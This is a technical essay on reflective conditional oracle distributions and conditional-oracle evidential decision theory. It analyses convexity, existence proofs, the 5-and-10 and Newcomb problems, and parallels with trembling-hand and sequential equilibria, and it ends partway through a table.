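Taylor took the convex hull because Kakutani's theorem requires convex sets. She wrote that the set of limits might always be convex, which would make the hull unnecessary, but that she had not proved this. There seems to be no published answer, but an example with two queries shows that the set is not always convex.

Let D be a program that returns the oracle's answer to one query, and let F be a program that returns its answer to a different one. Choose both queries so that each compares a conditional probability with itself, for instance (T, T, T, T) and (H, T, H, T). The two sides are always equal, so any answer is permitted. Now suppose that D never returns 1 under Q. Then the conditional probability

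r = P(F = 1 given D = 1)

is undefined at Q. At fully mixed distributions close to Q, it can have any value strictly between 0 and 1. D = 1 is so rare there that its relation to F makes almost no difference to the distribution as a whole.

Suppose two further queries are whether r is above 1/3 and whether it is above 1/2. The correct answers near Q depend on r.

| Value of r near Q | Above 1/3? | Above 1/2? |
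|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | no | no |
| between 1/3 and 1/2 | yes | no |
| above 1/2 | yes | yes |

If r is exactly 1/3, the first answer may be random but the second is certainly no. If r is exactly 1/2, the second answer may be random but the first is certainly yes. So at least one answer is always fixed, either the first at yes or the second at no, and this remains true in the limit. An equal mixture of the limit with r = 1/4 and the limit with r = 3/4 belongs to the convex hull, but half of its tables answer no to both queries and the other half answer yes to both. Neither answer is fixed, so the mixture is not the limit of any suitable sequence.

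Q itself can be such a mixture. Since the queries made by D and F permit any answer, Q can answer them so that D never returns 1. The rest of Q's answers can come half from tables correct for r = 1/4 and half from tables correct for r = 3/4. Then Q leads to itself, but only because of the hull.

A fully mixed distribution very close to this Q might have r = 1/4. The correct answers about it are always no and no, but Q gives those answers only half the time. A distribution that is right about this neighbour is therefore far from both Q and the neighbour, so the neighbour is not a near-equilibrium. The same is true for every other r. Q is an average of answers that are correct at different places near it, and no nearby distribution has Q's answers as its approximately correct ones.

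Taylor describes an equilibrium of this kind as "justified" by the existence of arbitrarily close almost-equilibria. A commenter on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* similarly described the oracle as "a limit of black boxes that are slightly wrong". Both descriptions are strictly true only of a distribution that is reflective without the hull.

The difference affects only queries that leave the oracle some freedom under the weaker condition, which are those that condition on an event of probability zero and those with a tie. Even for these queries, the hull has no effect if every limit gives the same answer, because every average of those limits gives it too. Taylor can therefore prove a result about an agent's choice by proving it for each limit separately. The hull matters when nearby distributions give different predictions of what would happen if the agent took an option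 that it never takes.

Taking the hull also doesn't make the set of all reflective distributions convex. Taylor listed whether this set is convex as a separate open question, and the self-fulfilling program from the discussion of ordinary reflective oracles answers it. In the new notation the program is M = O(M, T, H, T), and its fixed points are still 0, 1/2 and 1. If the set were convex, any mixture of a reflective distribution in which M always returns 0 and one in which it always returns 1 would also be reflective. But with a quarter of the weight on the second, M would return 1 with probability 1/4, which is not a fixed point. The reflective distributions in *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* do form a convex set, but that paper's definition excludes queries like this one, which depend on their own answers.

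### Existence without the hull

A reflective distribution exists even without the hull in its definition. The proof adds a little noise to the oracle, finds a fixed point, and then shrinks the noise to zero. *MIRIx Stanford report*, an account of a May 2015 workshop that Taylor attended, had already suggested this approach for ordinary reflective oracles, as a counterpart to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory. It proposed adding noise to the programs' oracle calls and taking the limit of reflective oracles for the noisy programs.

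For conditional oracles, let U be the distribution that gives every table the same probability, and let ε be a small number between 0 and 1. For any distribution R, define a noisy version of it by

R_ε = (1 − ε) R + ε U.

The noisy version R_ε is always fully mixed. We assign to each R the set of all distributions that R_ε weakly leads to. These sets are non-empty and convex, as we have already seen, and the graph of this assignment is closed because R_ε changes continuously with R. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives an R that belongs to its own assigned set, so R_ε weakly leads to R.

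R is thus correct about R_ε, and the two distributions differ only by the noise, so R_ε is a near-equilibrium. If we repeat this with ε shrinking to zero, then by compactness R converges to some distribution Q along a subsequence. R_ε converges to the same Q along that subsequence because the noise disappears. Q is then the limit of a sequence of fully mixed distributions and also of distributions that are correct about them, so it qualifies as reflective without any averaging.

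This argument doesn't require the convex hull or Carathéodory's theorem, and it proves a stronger result. Every distribution it produces is also reflective under Taylor's definition, because a convex hull contains the original set. One could therefore adopt the stricter definition and keep the existence theorem. The mixture of r = 1/4 and r = 3/4 would no longer count as reflective, and every reflective distribution would have near-equilibria arbitrarily close to it.

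### Infinitely many programs

Taylor also asked whether reflective conditional oracle distributions exist for infinite sets of programs, as ordinary reflective oracles do. This question seems to have no published answer either. The finite definition can't be used unchanged, because infinitely many programs give uncountably many tables, and no distribution can give each a positive probability. A natural substitute for "fully mixed" is to require that every finite pattern of answers have a positive probability.

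The space of distributions also becomes infinite-dimensional, so the version of Kakutani's theorem used above no longer applies. Glicksberg (1952) extended the theorem from Euclidean space to convex linear topological spaces, and Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version to prove that ordinary reflective oracles exist.

With these two changes, the argument from noise appears to work for programs that halt for all coin flips and oracle answers. Such a program can make only a bounded number of queries, so its probability of returning 1 depends on only finitely many entries in the table and changes continuously with Q, as the closed graph requires.

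Programs that finish only with probability 1, or that may run forever, are harder to handle. Fallenstein and colleagues relate each program's probability of returning 1 only to the probabilities for the states it could be in one step later. Suppose the next step is an oracle call that returns 1 with probability x. The program's probability of returning 1 is then x times the probability for the state after a 1, plus 1 − x times the probability for the state after a 0. This formula assumes that oracle calls are independent. When every call reads from the same table, an earlier answer can change the probability of a later one, so a proof for conditional oracles would have to account for all the answers a program has received.

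## How do its choices differ from those of evidential decision theory with an ordinary reflective oracle?

COEDT (conditional-oracle EDT) is Taylor's name for applying EDT with a reflective conditional oracle distribution. With only two options, the agent's whole program is a single query.

Let U be a program that runs the world, including the agent, and returns 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it doesn't. As before, a utility between 0 and 1 becomes a probability of winning. Let A be the agent's program, which returns 1 or 0 to indicate its choice. Finally, let N be a program that runs A and returns the opposite, so that N returns 1 exactly when the agent takes option 0. Then the agent is

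A = O(U, A, U, N).

The agent queries the oracle on whether P(U = 1 given A = 1) is larger than P(U = 1 given N = 1), that is, whether the agent is more likely to win given option 1 than given option 0. It takes option 1 if the oracle returns 1, and option 0 otherwise.

The three programs allow 81 different queries, and every table contains an answer to each of them. The agent reads only the answer to its own query, which we can call q. Some tables answer 1 to q and others answer 0, so a fully mixed distribution always gives both options a positive probability. (For three or more options, Taylor chains several two-option agents together, which causes problems of its own.)

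### Solving the 5-and-10 problem

Let option 1 be the 10 dollar bill and option 0 the 5. U returns 1 if the agent takes the 10, and flips a fair coin if it takes the 5. Let ε be the probability that the agent takes the 10, which is the total probability of the tables that answer 1 to q. The definition of a correct answer compares two products:

- P(U = 1 and A = 1) × P(N = 1) = ε(1 − ε)
- P(U = 1 and N = 1) × P(A = 1) = ε(1 − ε)/2

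| ε | Product for the 10 | Product for the 5 | Correct answer to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | take the 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00495 | take the 10 |
| 0.000001 | about 0.000001 | about 0.0000005 | take the 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | products alone don't settle it |

The product for the 10 is exactly twice the product for the 5 whenever ε is strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* extends this to the limit. Any reflective distribution Q is, by definition, a weighted average of distributions, each of which is a limit of correct answers about fully mixed distributions that converge to Q. Under each of those fully mixed distributions, ε is strictly between 0 and 1, so the correct answer to q is always "take the 10". A limit of distributions that always give this answer also always gives it, and so does any average of such limits, so under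 Q the agent takes the 10 with probability 1. In Taylor's version, the 5 is worth 0 instead of 1/2, so the product for the 5 is zero throughout, but the argument is the same.

COEDT loses the ordinary reflective oracle's bad fixed point, at which the agent always takes the 5, and keeps the good one.

It also changes what the agent believes at the fixed point it keeps. With an ordinary reflective oracle, the agent's estimate for the 5 could be anything. Under any fully mixed distribution, the chance of winning given the 5 is exactly 1/2. If we add coin-flipping programs to the set that let the agent ask whether this chance is above 0.49 or above 0.51, the oracle must answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A COEDT agent therefore takes the 10 because it correctly estimates that the 5 is worse.

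A COEDT agent would choose 10 dollars over 9.99 as reliably as over 5. If the payoff depends only on the agent's choice, and options 1 and 0 have utilities u₁ and u₀, the products are ε(1 − ε)u₁ and ε(1 − ε)u₀, so the option with the higher utility always has the larger product. An ordinary EDT agent could still get stuck on the 9.99.

### What the agent imagines when it considers the 5

Taylor wrote that, to the extent that COEDT has counterfactuals at all, they are worlds in which the oracle distribution is very close to the actual one but not quite reflective, and in which the agent takes the worse option with very small probability. This probability is called a tremble, after the trembling hand of game theory.

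If the agent takes the $10 in 999 cases out of 1,000, we evaluate the $5 by discarding every table that makes the agent take the $10 and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In each remaining case, the agent runs its usual program, makes its usual query, receives the wrong answer and takes the $5, and the world pays it $5. With a tremble of one in a million, the remaining tables are a thousand times rarer, but the estimate for the $5 is the same. At the limit, these tables have probability zero, and the oracle gives the answer that held as the tremble shrank.

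In CDT's counterfactual, the world receives an action that the agent's program did not return. In a near-equilibrium counterfactual, the program returns the action as usual, so somebody who had promised to pay $100 if the agent ever violated its program would owe nothing.

In a comment on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, one participant acknowledged that COEDT has its own problems because the nearby oracles are not reflective, which means that some of their answers are wrong. Every program in the world reads from the same table as the agent, so when the agent gets a wrong answer, other programs may too. This matters a great deal when the world contains a predictor, but not in the 5-and-10 problem, where no other program's behaviour affects the payoff.

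The counterfactual also resembles exploration, where an agent occasionally tries options that look worse in order to learn about them. *A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT part 1* suggests thinking of COEDT as learning from an infinite sequence of agents that explore less and less, none of which is a COEDT agent. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that explored by taking the $5 in one decision out of 100 would lose 5 cents per decision on average. A COEDT agent loses nothing this way, because only the agents in the sequence explore.

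### When trembles make no difference

The treatment of zero-probability options matters only when the agent has such an option. If the agent takes both options with positive probability, either kind of oracle has to compare their estimates correctly, so the agent can randomise between them only if the estimates are equal.

With two identical 10 dollar bills, for instance, the two products are equal for every ε, so the agent may take the first bill with any probability. The same is true of EDT with an ordinary reflective oracle.

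Trembles can still break a tie. Suppose that the second bill comes with a free lottery ticket, which wins only if the oracle answers 1 to some query that permits any answer, such as whether one fair coin is more likely than another to land heads. If the oracle always answers 0, the ticket never wins, and an ordinary EDT agent is indifferent between the bills. But under any fully mixed distribution the ticket sometimes wins, which makes the second bill strictly better, so a COEDT agent always takes it. The difference between the two theories disappears completely only if every option, and every event that determines what the options pay, has a positive probability.

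### Newcomb's problem with a repeated query

COEDT also differs from ordinary EDT in a way unrelated to probability zero. A conditional oracle always gives the same answer when a query is repeated, whereas repeated calls to the oracle of Fallenstein and colleagues are independent.

Newcomb's problem shows what this changes. An agent may take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. CDT takes both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and taking both always yields $1,000 more. EDT is supposed to take only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the box is full. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls it odd that this problem originally motivated CDT, since its intended readers now count the problem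 against CDT.

Taylor's post doesn't discuss Newcomb's problem, so the results below are derived from the definitions. Option 1 is taking one box, and option 0 is taking both. Each payoff is divided by the largest possible payoff, 1,001,000, to turn it into a probability of winning.

Suppose first that the predictor repeats the agent's own query q, or equivalently that it runs a copy of the agent. For a COEDT agent, the predictor and the agent read the same entry of the same table, so the prediction is always correct, including in the cases where the agent trembles. If the agent takes one box with probability ε, the products are

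- ε(1 − ε) × 1,000,000/1,001,000 for one box
- ε(1 − ε) × 1,000/1,001,000 for both boxes

The first is 1,000 times the second for every ε strictly between 0 and 1. The agent takes one box under every reflective distribution, by the same argument as in the 5-and-10 problem.

Now give the problem to an EDT agent with an ordinary reflective oracle. The agent and the predictor make the same query, but their calls are independent. If each call returns "one box" with probability s, the opaque box is full with probability s whatever the agent does. The estimates are therefore

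- 1,000,000s dollars for one box
- 1,000,000s + 1,000 dollars for both boxes

At s = 0.99 these are 990,000 and 991,000. The predictor is right about 98 percent of the time, since the two calls agree with probability 0.99² + 0.01², but only because the agent nearly always does the same thing. When the agent does take both boxes, the predictor is no more likely than usual to have predicted it. The agent's action is therefore no evidence about the prediction, so EDT makes the same comparison as CDT and prefers both boxes. The *MIRIx Stanford report* makes the general point that evidential counterfactuals are the same as causal ones in games where the players' actions are independent.

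We can check this against the definition of a reflective oracle. The agent from the 5-and-10 problem queries the oracle about a program that runs the world twice, and here that program returns 1 with probability

1/2 − s(1 − s)/2,002.

This probability is below 1/2 whenever s is strictly between 0 and 1, so the oracle must answer "both boxes". The only possible fixed points are s = 0 and s = 1, where the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer.

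An ordinary EDT agent can technically also settle on taking one box. But this fixed point, at s = 1, depends on an undefined estimate for taking both boxes, just as the bad fixed point in the 5-and-10 problem depended on an undefined estimate for the 10. If the agent takes both boxes with any positive probability, the oracle has to recommend taking both, and the agent ends up at s = 0 with 1,000 dollars. Trembles therefore remove the profitable fixed point in Newcomb's problem. If we had added trembles to the ordinary reflective oracle but kept its calls independent, the agent would always take the 10 in the 5-and-10 problem and always leave with 1,000 dollars in Newcomb's problem.

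The common view that EDT takes one box assumes that the prediction depends on the same random event as the action. With an ordinary reflective oracle, we can arrange this by having the world call the agent once and pass the result to the predictor. EDT then estimates $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both whenever s is strictly between 0 and 1. However, this predictor is given the agent's choice instead of computing it separately.

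COEDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because it has a shared table and also conditions on the agent's action. The shared table alone is not enough. The Stanford workshop also considered a probability distribution over deterministic oracles, but kept causal counterfactuals. The players in that version took account of correlations between the other players' actions and ignored any correlation with their own. Such an agent holds the probability of a full box fixed and takes both boxes. Taylor's next version, in *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles*, doesn't let a query depend on its own answer, which excludes a predictor that repeats the agent's query.

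### When the predictor makes its own query

A predictor with access to the oracle has no need to repeat q. It could make a separate query about the agent, such as whether P(A = 1) is above 1/2. In the notation for conditional oracles this is

r = (A, T, H, T),

where T always returns 1 and H is a fair coin flip. The predictor fills the opaque box if the answer is 1.

This changes nothing for ordinary EDT, because the two calls were already independent. The agent still expects 1,000 dollars more from taking both boxes.

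It changes a lot for COEDT, because the answers to q and r are now different entries in the table. A reflective distribution can make them agree with probability 1, but the trembles determine whether they also agree in the rare cases where the agent does something unusual. The trembles are matched if the answer to r usually changes when the answer to q does, and independent if a change in one answer doesn't make a change in the other more likely.

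Each row in the table below starts from an outcome in which the prediction is correct and then adds trembles. With matched trembles, both answers change together 1 percent of the time, and each changes alone 0.01 percent of the time. With independent trembles, each answer changes 1 percent of the time.

| Starting outcome | Trembles | Estimate for one box | Estimate for both boxes | Correct answer to q | Correct answer to r |
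|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box, full | matched | $999,899 | $10,901 | take one | fill the box |
| one box, full | independent | $990,000 | $991,000 | take both | fill the box |
| both boxes, empty | matched | $990,099 | $1,101 | take one | leave it empty |
| both boxes, empty | independent | $10,000 | $11,000 | take both | leave it empty |

In the top row, the correct answers are the ones we started from, and this stays true as the trembles shrink to zero if the unmatched trembles shrink faster than the matched ones. So "one box, full" is the limit both of fully mixed distributions and of the correct answers about them, as the definition requires. The bottom row shows the same for "both boxes, empty". In the two middle rows, the correct answer to q is the opposite of the starting one, so those trembles don't support the outcome they were added to.

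A complete distribution must also answer every other query correctly. The set contains five programs (U, A, N, T and H), which allow 625 queries, but no program reads the answers to any query except q and r. We can therefore choose the trembles for q and r first, work out the correct answers to the other 623 queries, and fill them in with small trembles of their own. These answers might vary along the sequence, but they have only finitely many possible combinations, so some combination recurs infinitely often and we can keep only the terms where it occurs. Both outcomes therefore belong to complete reflective distributions.

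Taking one box is better even if the prediction only rarely changes with the agent's trembles. Let m be the proportion of the agent's trembles in which the prediction changes too. When the trembles are small and the usual outcome is "one box, full", taking one box is worth about 1,000,000 dollars and taking both is worth about 1,000,000(1 − m) + 1,000. When the usual outcome is "both boxes, empty", taking one box is worth about 1,000,000m and taking both is worth about 1,000. In each case, one box is better if m is above 0.001 and worse if it is below. So the agent takes both boxes only if the prediction almost never changes when the agent trembles. But a distribution is reflective if even one suitable sequence exists, and that sequence doesn't have to be typical.

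In a third kind of reflective distribution, the agent takes one box exactly half the time. The answer to r is then unconstrained because P(A = 1) equals the threshold. The answer to q is also unconstrained if both options have the same expected value. For example, if the box is full with probability 0.5005 when the agent takes only that box and 0.4995 when it takes both, each option is worth 500,500 dollars. The agent takes each option with positive probability, so this outcome doesn't rely on the limits. It needs a shared table, because with independent calls the box would be equally likely to be full either way.

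Even a trivial change of wording can separate the predictor's query from the agent's. Let N₂ be a second copy of N, and suppose the predictor uses the query (U, A, U, N₂). This query is equivalent to q, so the two always have the same correct answer. But it is a different entry in the table, so its trembles can be matched with those of q or independent of them, and both outcomes are again reflective. A COEDT agent is therefore certain to take one box if the predictor runs the agent's program, but not if the predictor asks the oracle an equivalent question.

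## What justifies judging an option by near-equilibria?

Taylor designed the conditional oracle to make an EDT agent take the 10, so its success in that problem is weak evidence that near-equilibria are the right way to evaluate options in general. She trusts them because the bad fixed point is so unstable.

### The instability argument

Let s again be the probability that the agent takes the 10. The low estimate for the 10 that keeps an ordinary EDT agent taking the 5 is possible only at s = 0, where the estimate is 0/0. At every higher s, the estimate is exactly right. Taylor argues that a belief should not guide the agent's choice if any doubt would overturn it.

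Calculus treats 0/0 in a similar way. The slope of a curve at a point would be a rise of zero divided by a run of zero, so we define it as the limit of slopes over shorter and shorter intervals. In the 5-and-10 problem, 1 is the only estimate for taking the 10 that doesn't jump when s reaches zero.

The agent at s = 0 is certain that it will take the 5, and it is right. But it is certain only because its estimate for the 10 is low, so the certainty can't justify the estimate. If the certainty had some independent basis, there would be good reason to ignore what the agent would believe if it were less certain.

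In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor asks only for an equilibrium that is "not-extremely-unstable". The equilibrium need not be dynamically stable, meaning that a system starting near it would return to it. For example, the self-fulfilling program M returns whatever the oracle predicts it will return, and one of its fixed points is to return 1 half the time. This fixed point is dynamically unstable, because if the probability rises to 51 percent, the correct prediction becomes 1 and M then always returns 1. It is still reflective, because there are fully mixed distributions arbitrarily close to it in which M returns 1 exactly half the time, and for those any prediction is correct.

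The existence theorem would also fail if we required dynamic stability, because the liar program's only fixed point, where the oracle answers 1 half the time, is unstable. If the oracle answers 1 slightly more often than that, the correct answer becomes 0. Once the oracle always answers 0, the correct answer becomes 1, so repeatedly correcting the oracle makes it alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

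Taylor's condition therefore rejects a fixed point only if every kind of small tremble rules it out. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that makes its own query, independent trembles rule out "one box, full" and matched trembles rule out "both boxes, empty". Both outcomes are still reflective, because each holds under some other kind of tremble.

The argument also depends on exact calculation. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* warns that conditional estimates may be nonsensical when the agent almost certainly won't take the action. Suppose the agent takes the 10 with probability one in a million, and knows the probability of "takes the 10 and wins" only to within one in a million. Its estimate of the chance of winning if it takes the 10 could then be anything from 0 to 1. A reflective oracle makes no such errors, but an agent that approximated one would need trembles much larger than its errors.

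### Trembling hands

Game theorists have used small mistakes to rule out fragile equilibria since the 1970s. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) wanted to exclude equilibria that prescribe irrational behaviour in parts of a game that the players never reach. His earlier definition, now called subgame perfection, did not exclude all of them, so he introduced what game theorists call trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

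In a simple example, two players each have a button and choose whether to press it. If both press, each gets a dollar, and otherwise neither gets anything.

| | Second player presses | Second player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **First player presses** | $1, $1 | $0, $0 |
| **First player doesn't** | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Both players pressing is a Nash equilibrium. Neither pressing is also an equilibrium, because a player who pressed alone would still get nothing. Suppose, though, that the second player presses by mistake one time in 100. The first player then expects one cent from pressing and nothing from not pressing. Pressing is strictly better however rare the mistakes are, so the equilibrium in which neither presses fails Selten's test.

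A Nash equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of fully mixed strategies converges to it and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to every member of the sequence. Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has such an equilibrium. Taylor noted the similarity to COEDT. Her fully mixed distributions correspond to Selten's fully mixed strategies, and the correct answers about those distributions correspond to the best replies.

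The Stanford workshop's counterpart for ordinary reflective oracles is the trembling-hand reflective oracle, a limit of reflective oracles for programs with noisy oracle calls. It is enough to solve the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose a fair coin flip replaces the oracle's answer in 2 percent of calls. The EDT agent then takes the 10 with a probability s between 0.01 and 0.99, whatever the oracle does. The program the agent asks the oracle about returns 1 with probability 1/2 + s(1 − s)/4. This is always above a half, so the oracle's answer must favor the 10. The agent therefore takes the 10 99 percent of the time, and this rises to 100 percent as the noise goes to zero. The conditional oracle mainly adds the shared table, which matters in Newcomb's problem but not here.

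### Beliefs after unexpected moves

A second precedent uses limits to define beliefs. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) require every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. A player who has to move therefore needs beliefs about how the game reached that situation, even if the equilibrium gives it probability zero.

For example, suppose the first player chooses Stay, Left or Right. If they choose Stay, the game ends. Otherwise the second player moves, knowing only that the first didn't choose Stay. If the first player always chooses Stay in equilibrium, the probability of Left given that they didn't choose Stay is 0/0.

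Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition fills this gap. Beliefs are consistent if they are the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives along some sequence of fully mixed strategies converging to the equilibrium strategies. If the first player trembles to Left with probability 3ε and to Right with probability ε, the second player's belief in Left is 3/4 for every ε, and so also in the limit. If the probabilities are instead ε and ε², the belief in Left is 1/(1 + ε), which converges to 1 as ε goes to 0. Other sequences give every other value between 0 and 1, so the condition allows any belief in this game.

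Selten requires the strategy to be a best reply all along the sequence, whereas Kreps and Wilson require it to be optimal only in the limit. Taylor's definition is like Selten's, so a COEDT agent always takes the bill with the free lottery ticket, even though the ticket never wins in the limit. Under Kreps and Wilson's requirement, the agent would be indifferent. Such cases are rare, since Pimienta and Shen show in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide in generic games, meaning for almost all choices of payoffs.

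Consistency has itself been hard to justify. Bonanno, in *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision*, calls it "purely technical" and describes it as an attempt to capture the idea that people should revise their beliefs as little as possible. He shows that it amounts to a shared ranking of possible histories by plausibility. A player who learns something unexpected believes that one of the most plausible histories consistent with it has occurred. Among other conditions on the ranking, an unexpected action must add the same amount of implausibility to all histories that the player taking it can't tell apart.

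### How far the precedent goes

Although these precedents share mathematics with COEDT, they support it less than one might expect. In game theory, trembles supply beliefs about what the other players do. A player evaluates their own current move by changing it while holding the others' strategies fixed, which is the causal rule. If the 5-and-10 problem is treated as a one-player game, taking the 5 is not a Nash equilibrium, because the player gains by switching, so there is nothing for trembles to rule out.

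Selten treats each decision as if a separate agent made it, which lets a player take account of their own possible mistakes at other points in the game. But trembles in his account still don't define the consequences of the current move, which is what COEDT uses them for. The precedent therefore supports using limits to form beliefs about events of probability zero, but Taylor needs a further argument that an agent should evaluate its own options this way.

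The trembles also differ in whether they can be correlated. Selten's players, like Kreps and Wilson's, make their mistakes independently, so if two players move at the same time, an observer who sees one make a mistake learns nothing about the other's move. In a conditional oracle distribution, every program reads the same table, and the errors in that table can be correlated in any way.

Independence needs a defence too. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) show that in games with more than two players, trembling-hand perfection requires players to share their beliefs about any third player and to treat the others' choices as independent in a strong sense. They call the independence requirement stringent and "perhaps not totally compelling". Their doubt concerns correlations among a player's opponents, whereas COEDT also allows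 an opponent's error to be correlated with the agent's own.

### A betting argument

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, defends conditional estimates on different grounds. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he claims that he can Dutch-book any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Dutch-booking an agent means offering it bets that it accepts one at a time but that lose it money overall, whatever happens. Demski concludes that EDT gives the correct counterfactuals.

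In one such argument, the value of a ticket depends on how some action turns out. Conditional on taking the action, the agent expects the ticket to be worth 80 cents, but its counterfactual expectation is 50 cents.

1. Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker sells it the ticket for 75 cents, with a full refund if it doesn't take the action. The agent accepts, because it expects 80 cents if the sale stands.
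2. When the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 55 cents if it takes the action. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectation of 50 cents, so it plans to sell.

The agent loses 20 cents if it takes the action and breaks even if it doesn't. If it also accepts a small bet that it will take the action, at odds it considers fair, it loses money either way. An agent that foresaw the second offer could refuse the first, so the argument assumes that the agent judges each offer separately.

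If the agent never takes the action, the bookmaker always refunds the 75 cents and can't profit from even an absurd estimate. If the agent takes the action one time in a million, the bookmaker gains an average of 20 millionths of a cent per attempt. Demski's argument therefore doesn't cover options of probability zero, which cause trouble in the 5-and-10 problem. He acknowledges that cancelling bets whose conditions fail doesn't seem compatible with usable estimates for such options. He expects his agents would still need a "chicken rule", which makes an agent take any action it becomes certain it won't take.

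Bets without refunds don't help. Demski imagines repeated rounds of a small Newcomb's problem, with $1 in one box and possibly $10 in the other. On one hypothesis, the agent always gets $1 more by taking both boxes. On another, taking one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1. Suppose the agent mostly believes the first hypothesis, but takes one box and gets $10. It then believes that taking both would have paid $11, and never observes anything that could correct that belief. Anyone who bet that taking both would have paid $1 has probably lost the money for good, because the agent settles the bet using its existing beliefs.

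The betting argument is still useful when combined with Taylor's. In a near-equilibrium, every option has a positive probability, so the bookmaker can exploit any gap between the two expectations. If we also assume that an agent's estimates shouldn't jump when a tremble disappears, we get COEDT's estimates at the limit. No bet can enforce that assumption, so we have to justify it with the instability argument.

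Demski doesn't fully endorse EDT either. EDT agents do badly in a puzzle called Troll Bridge, in which an agent proves that crossing a bridge would be disastrous and so never crosses, although crossing would have been safe. Demski wants counterfactual expectations to match conditional ones in real situations without the agent calculating one from the other, but he hasn't yet constructed a theory that does this.

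### Judging by an oracle that errs

Because the nearby oracles are not reflective, the tables in which the agent trembles may also be wrong about other things. These errors can lead the agent to make the bad choice again. Suppose the world pays for the chosen bill only if the oracle correctly answers whether a program that always returns 1 is more likely to return 1 than a fair coin flip. Under every reflective distribution, the oracle answers this easy query correctly, so the condition is met and taking the 10 still pays $10.

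Suppose the agent always takes the 5, and add matched trembles, so that in 1 percent of cases the agent takes the 10 and the easy answer is wrong. Each error also occurs alone in 0.01 percent of cases. When the agent takes the 10, the easy answer is almost always wrong and the world pays nothing, so the estimate for the 10 is about 10 cents. The estimate for the 5 is almost $5. The correct answer to the agent's query is therefore "take the 5", and it remains so as the trembles shrink, provided the unmatched errors shrink faster. Always taking the 5 is then the limit of fully mixed distributions and of the correct answers about them, so it is reflective. Taylor's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers a problem in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action.

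Independent trembles would prevent this. If each answer is wrong 1 percent of the time independently of the other, the estimates are $9.90 and $4.95, and the agent takes the 10. But if all trembles had to be independent, a COEDT agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor made its own query. The agent needs correlated trembles to treat its choice as evidence about the prediction, but the same correlation lets it treat taking the 10 as evidence that the oracle has failed. Taylor later found that correlated trembles can also mislead an agent with three options.

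A defender of COEDT can point out that any theory has to change something to describe an action that the agent is certain not to take. CDT keeps the oracle correct but breaks the connection between the agent's program and its action, while COEDT keeps that connection and makes the oracle wrong. COEDT's weakness is that its definition doesn't limit how far the error spreads.

Sequential equilibrium has a related weakness. A consistent belief is a limit of reasonable beliefs, but Kreps and Ramey (1987) show in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that it need not fit any single conjecture about the opponents' strategies. Kreps and Wilson had claimed that it always does. Taylor's convex hull goes further by allowing averages of several limits.

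A commenter on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* praised the result but remained sceptical of any decision theory that depends on a black box. The worry has some merit, because under COEDT the agent's choice can depend on which oracle it happens to have. In Newcomb's problem with a separate query, the same program takes one box and gets $1,000,000 under some reflective distributions, but takes both boxes and gets only $1,000 under others. One would expect a theory of rational choice to explain this difference rather than let it depend on the oracle.

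### Conditioning on zero without trembles

One can also avoid 0/0 by not defining conditional probability as a ratio. In a Popper function, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, the probability of A given B is a basic quantity that can exist even when B has probability zero. The main axiom is

P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).

If P(B given C) is zero, both sides of the product rule, P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C), are zero whatever the value of P(A given B and C). B still has probability 1 given itself, so beliefs conditional on B must assign all their probability to cases in which B happens.

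This is enough to remove the bad fixed point. Let the possibilities be all combinations of oracle tables and coin flips. Some tables make the agent take the 10, and the world pays $10 under every one of them, so the probability of winning given the 10 is 1 even if the agent never takes it. The axioms don't determine the estimate for the 5 at the good fixed point. The world represents the value of the 5 by a fair coin flip, and the axioms don't require a fair coin to stay fair given an event of probability zero, so the estimate could be anything from 0 to 1. Taylor's near-equilibria give 1/2, because the coins remain fair and independent of the table in all of them.

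Lexicographic probabilities resemble near-equilibria more closely. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991), an agent has a ranked list of probability distributions. It compares options by expected utility under the first, breaks ties with the second, and so on. The paper's example is a die that might land on a face, an edge or a corner. The first distribution covers the six faces, the second the twelve edges and the third the eight corners. An edge is infinitely less likely than a face, but the agent doesn't treat it as impossible. To condition on an event, the agent drops every distribution that gives the event probability zero and conditions the others in the usual way. If it learns that the die didn't land on a face, the distribution over edges becomes the first in its list.

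Lee (2012) notes in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences* that when the distributions in the list don't overlap, we can read them as beliefs conditional on events of probability zero, in Alfréd Rényi's sense. Rényi, like Popper, took conditional probability as basic.

Blume and colleagues prove in their paper on equilibrium refinements that, for a finite set of possibilities, ranked lists and convergent sequences of trembles are interchangeable. Taylor uses a finite number of tables, so we can restate her limits as ranked lists. The following two lists describe "one box, full" in Newcomb's problem when the predictor makes its own query.

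| Rank | Matched trembles | Independent trembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one box, full | one box, full |
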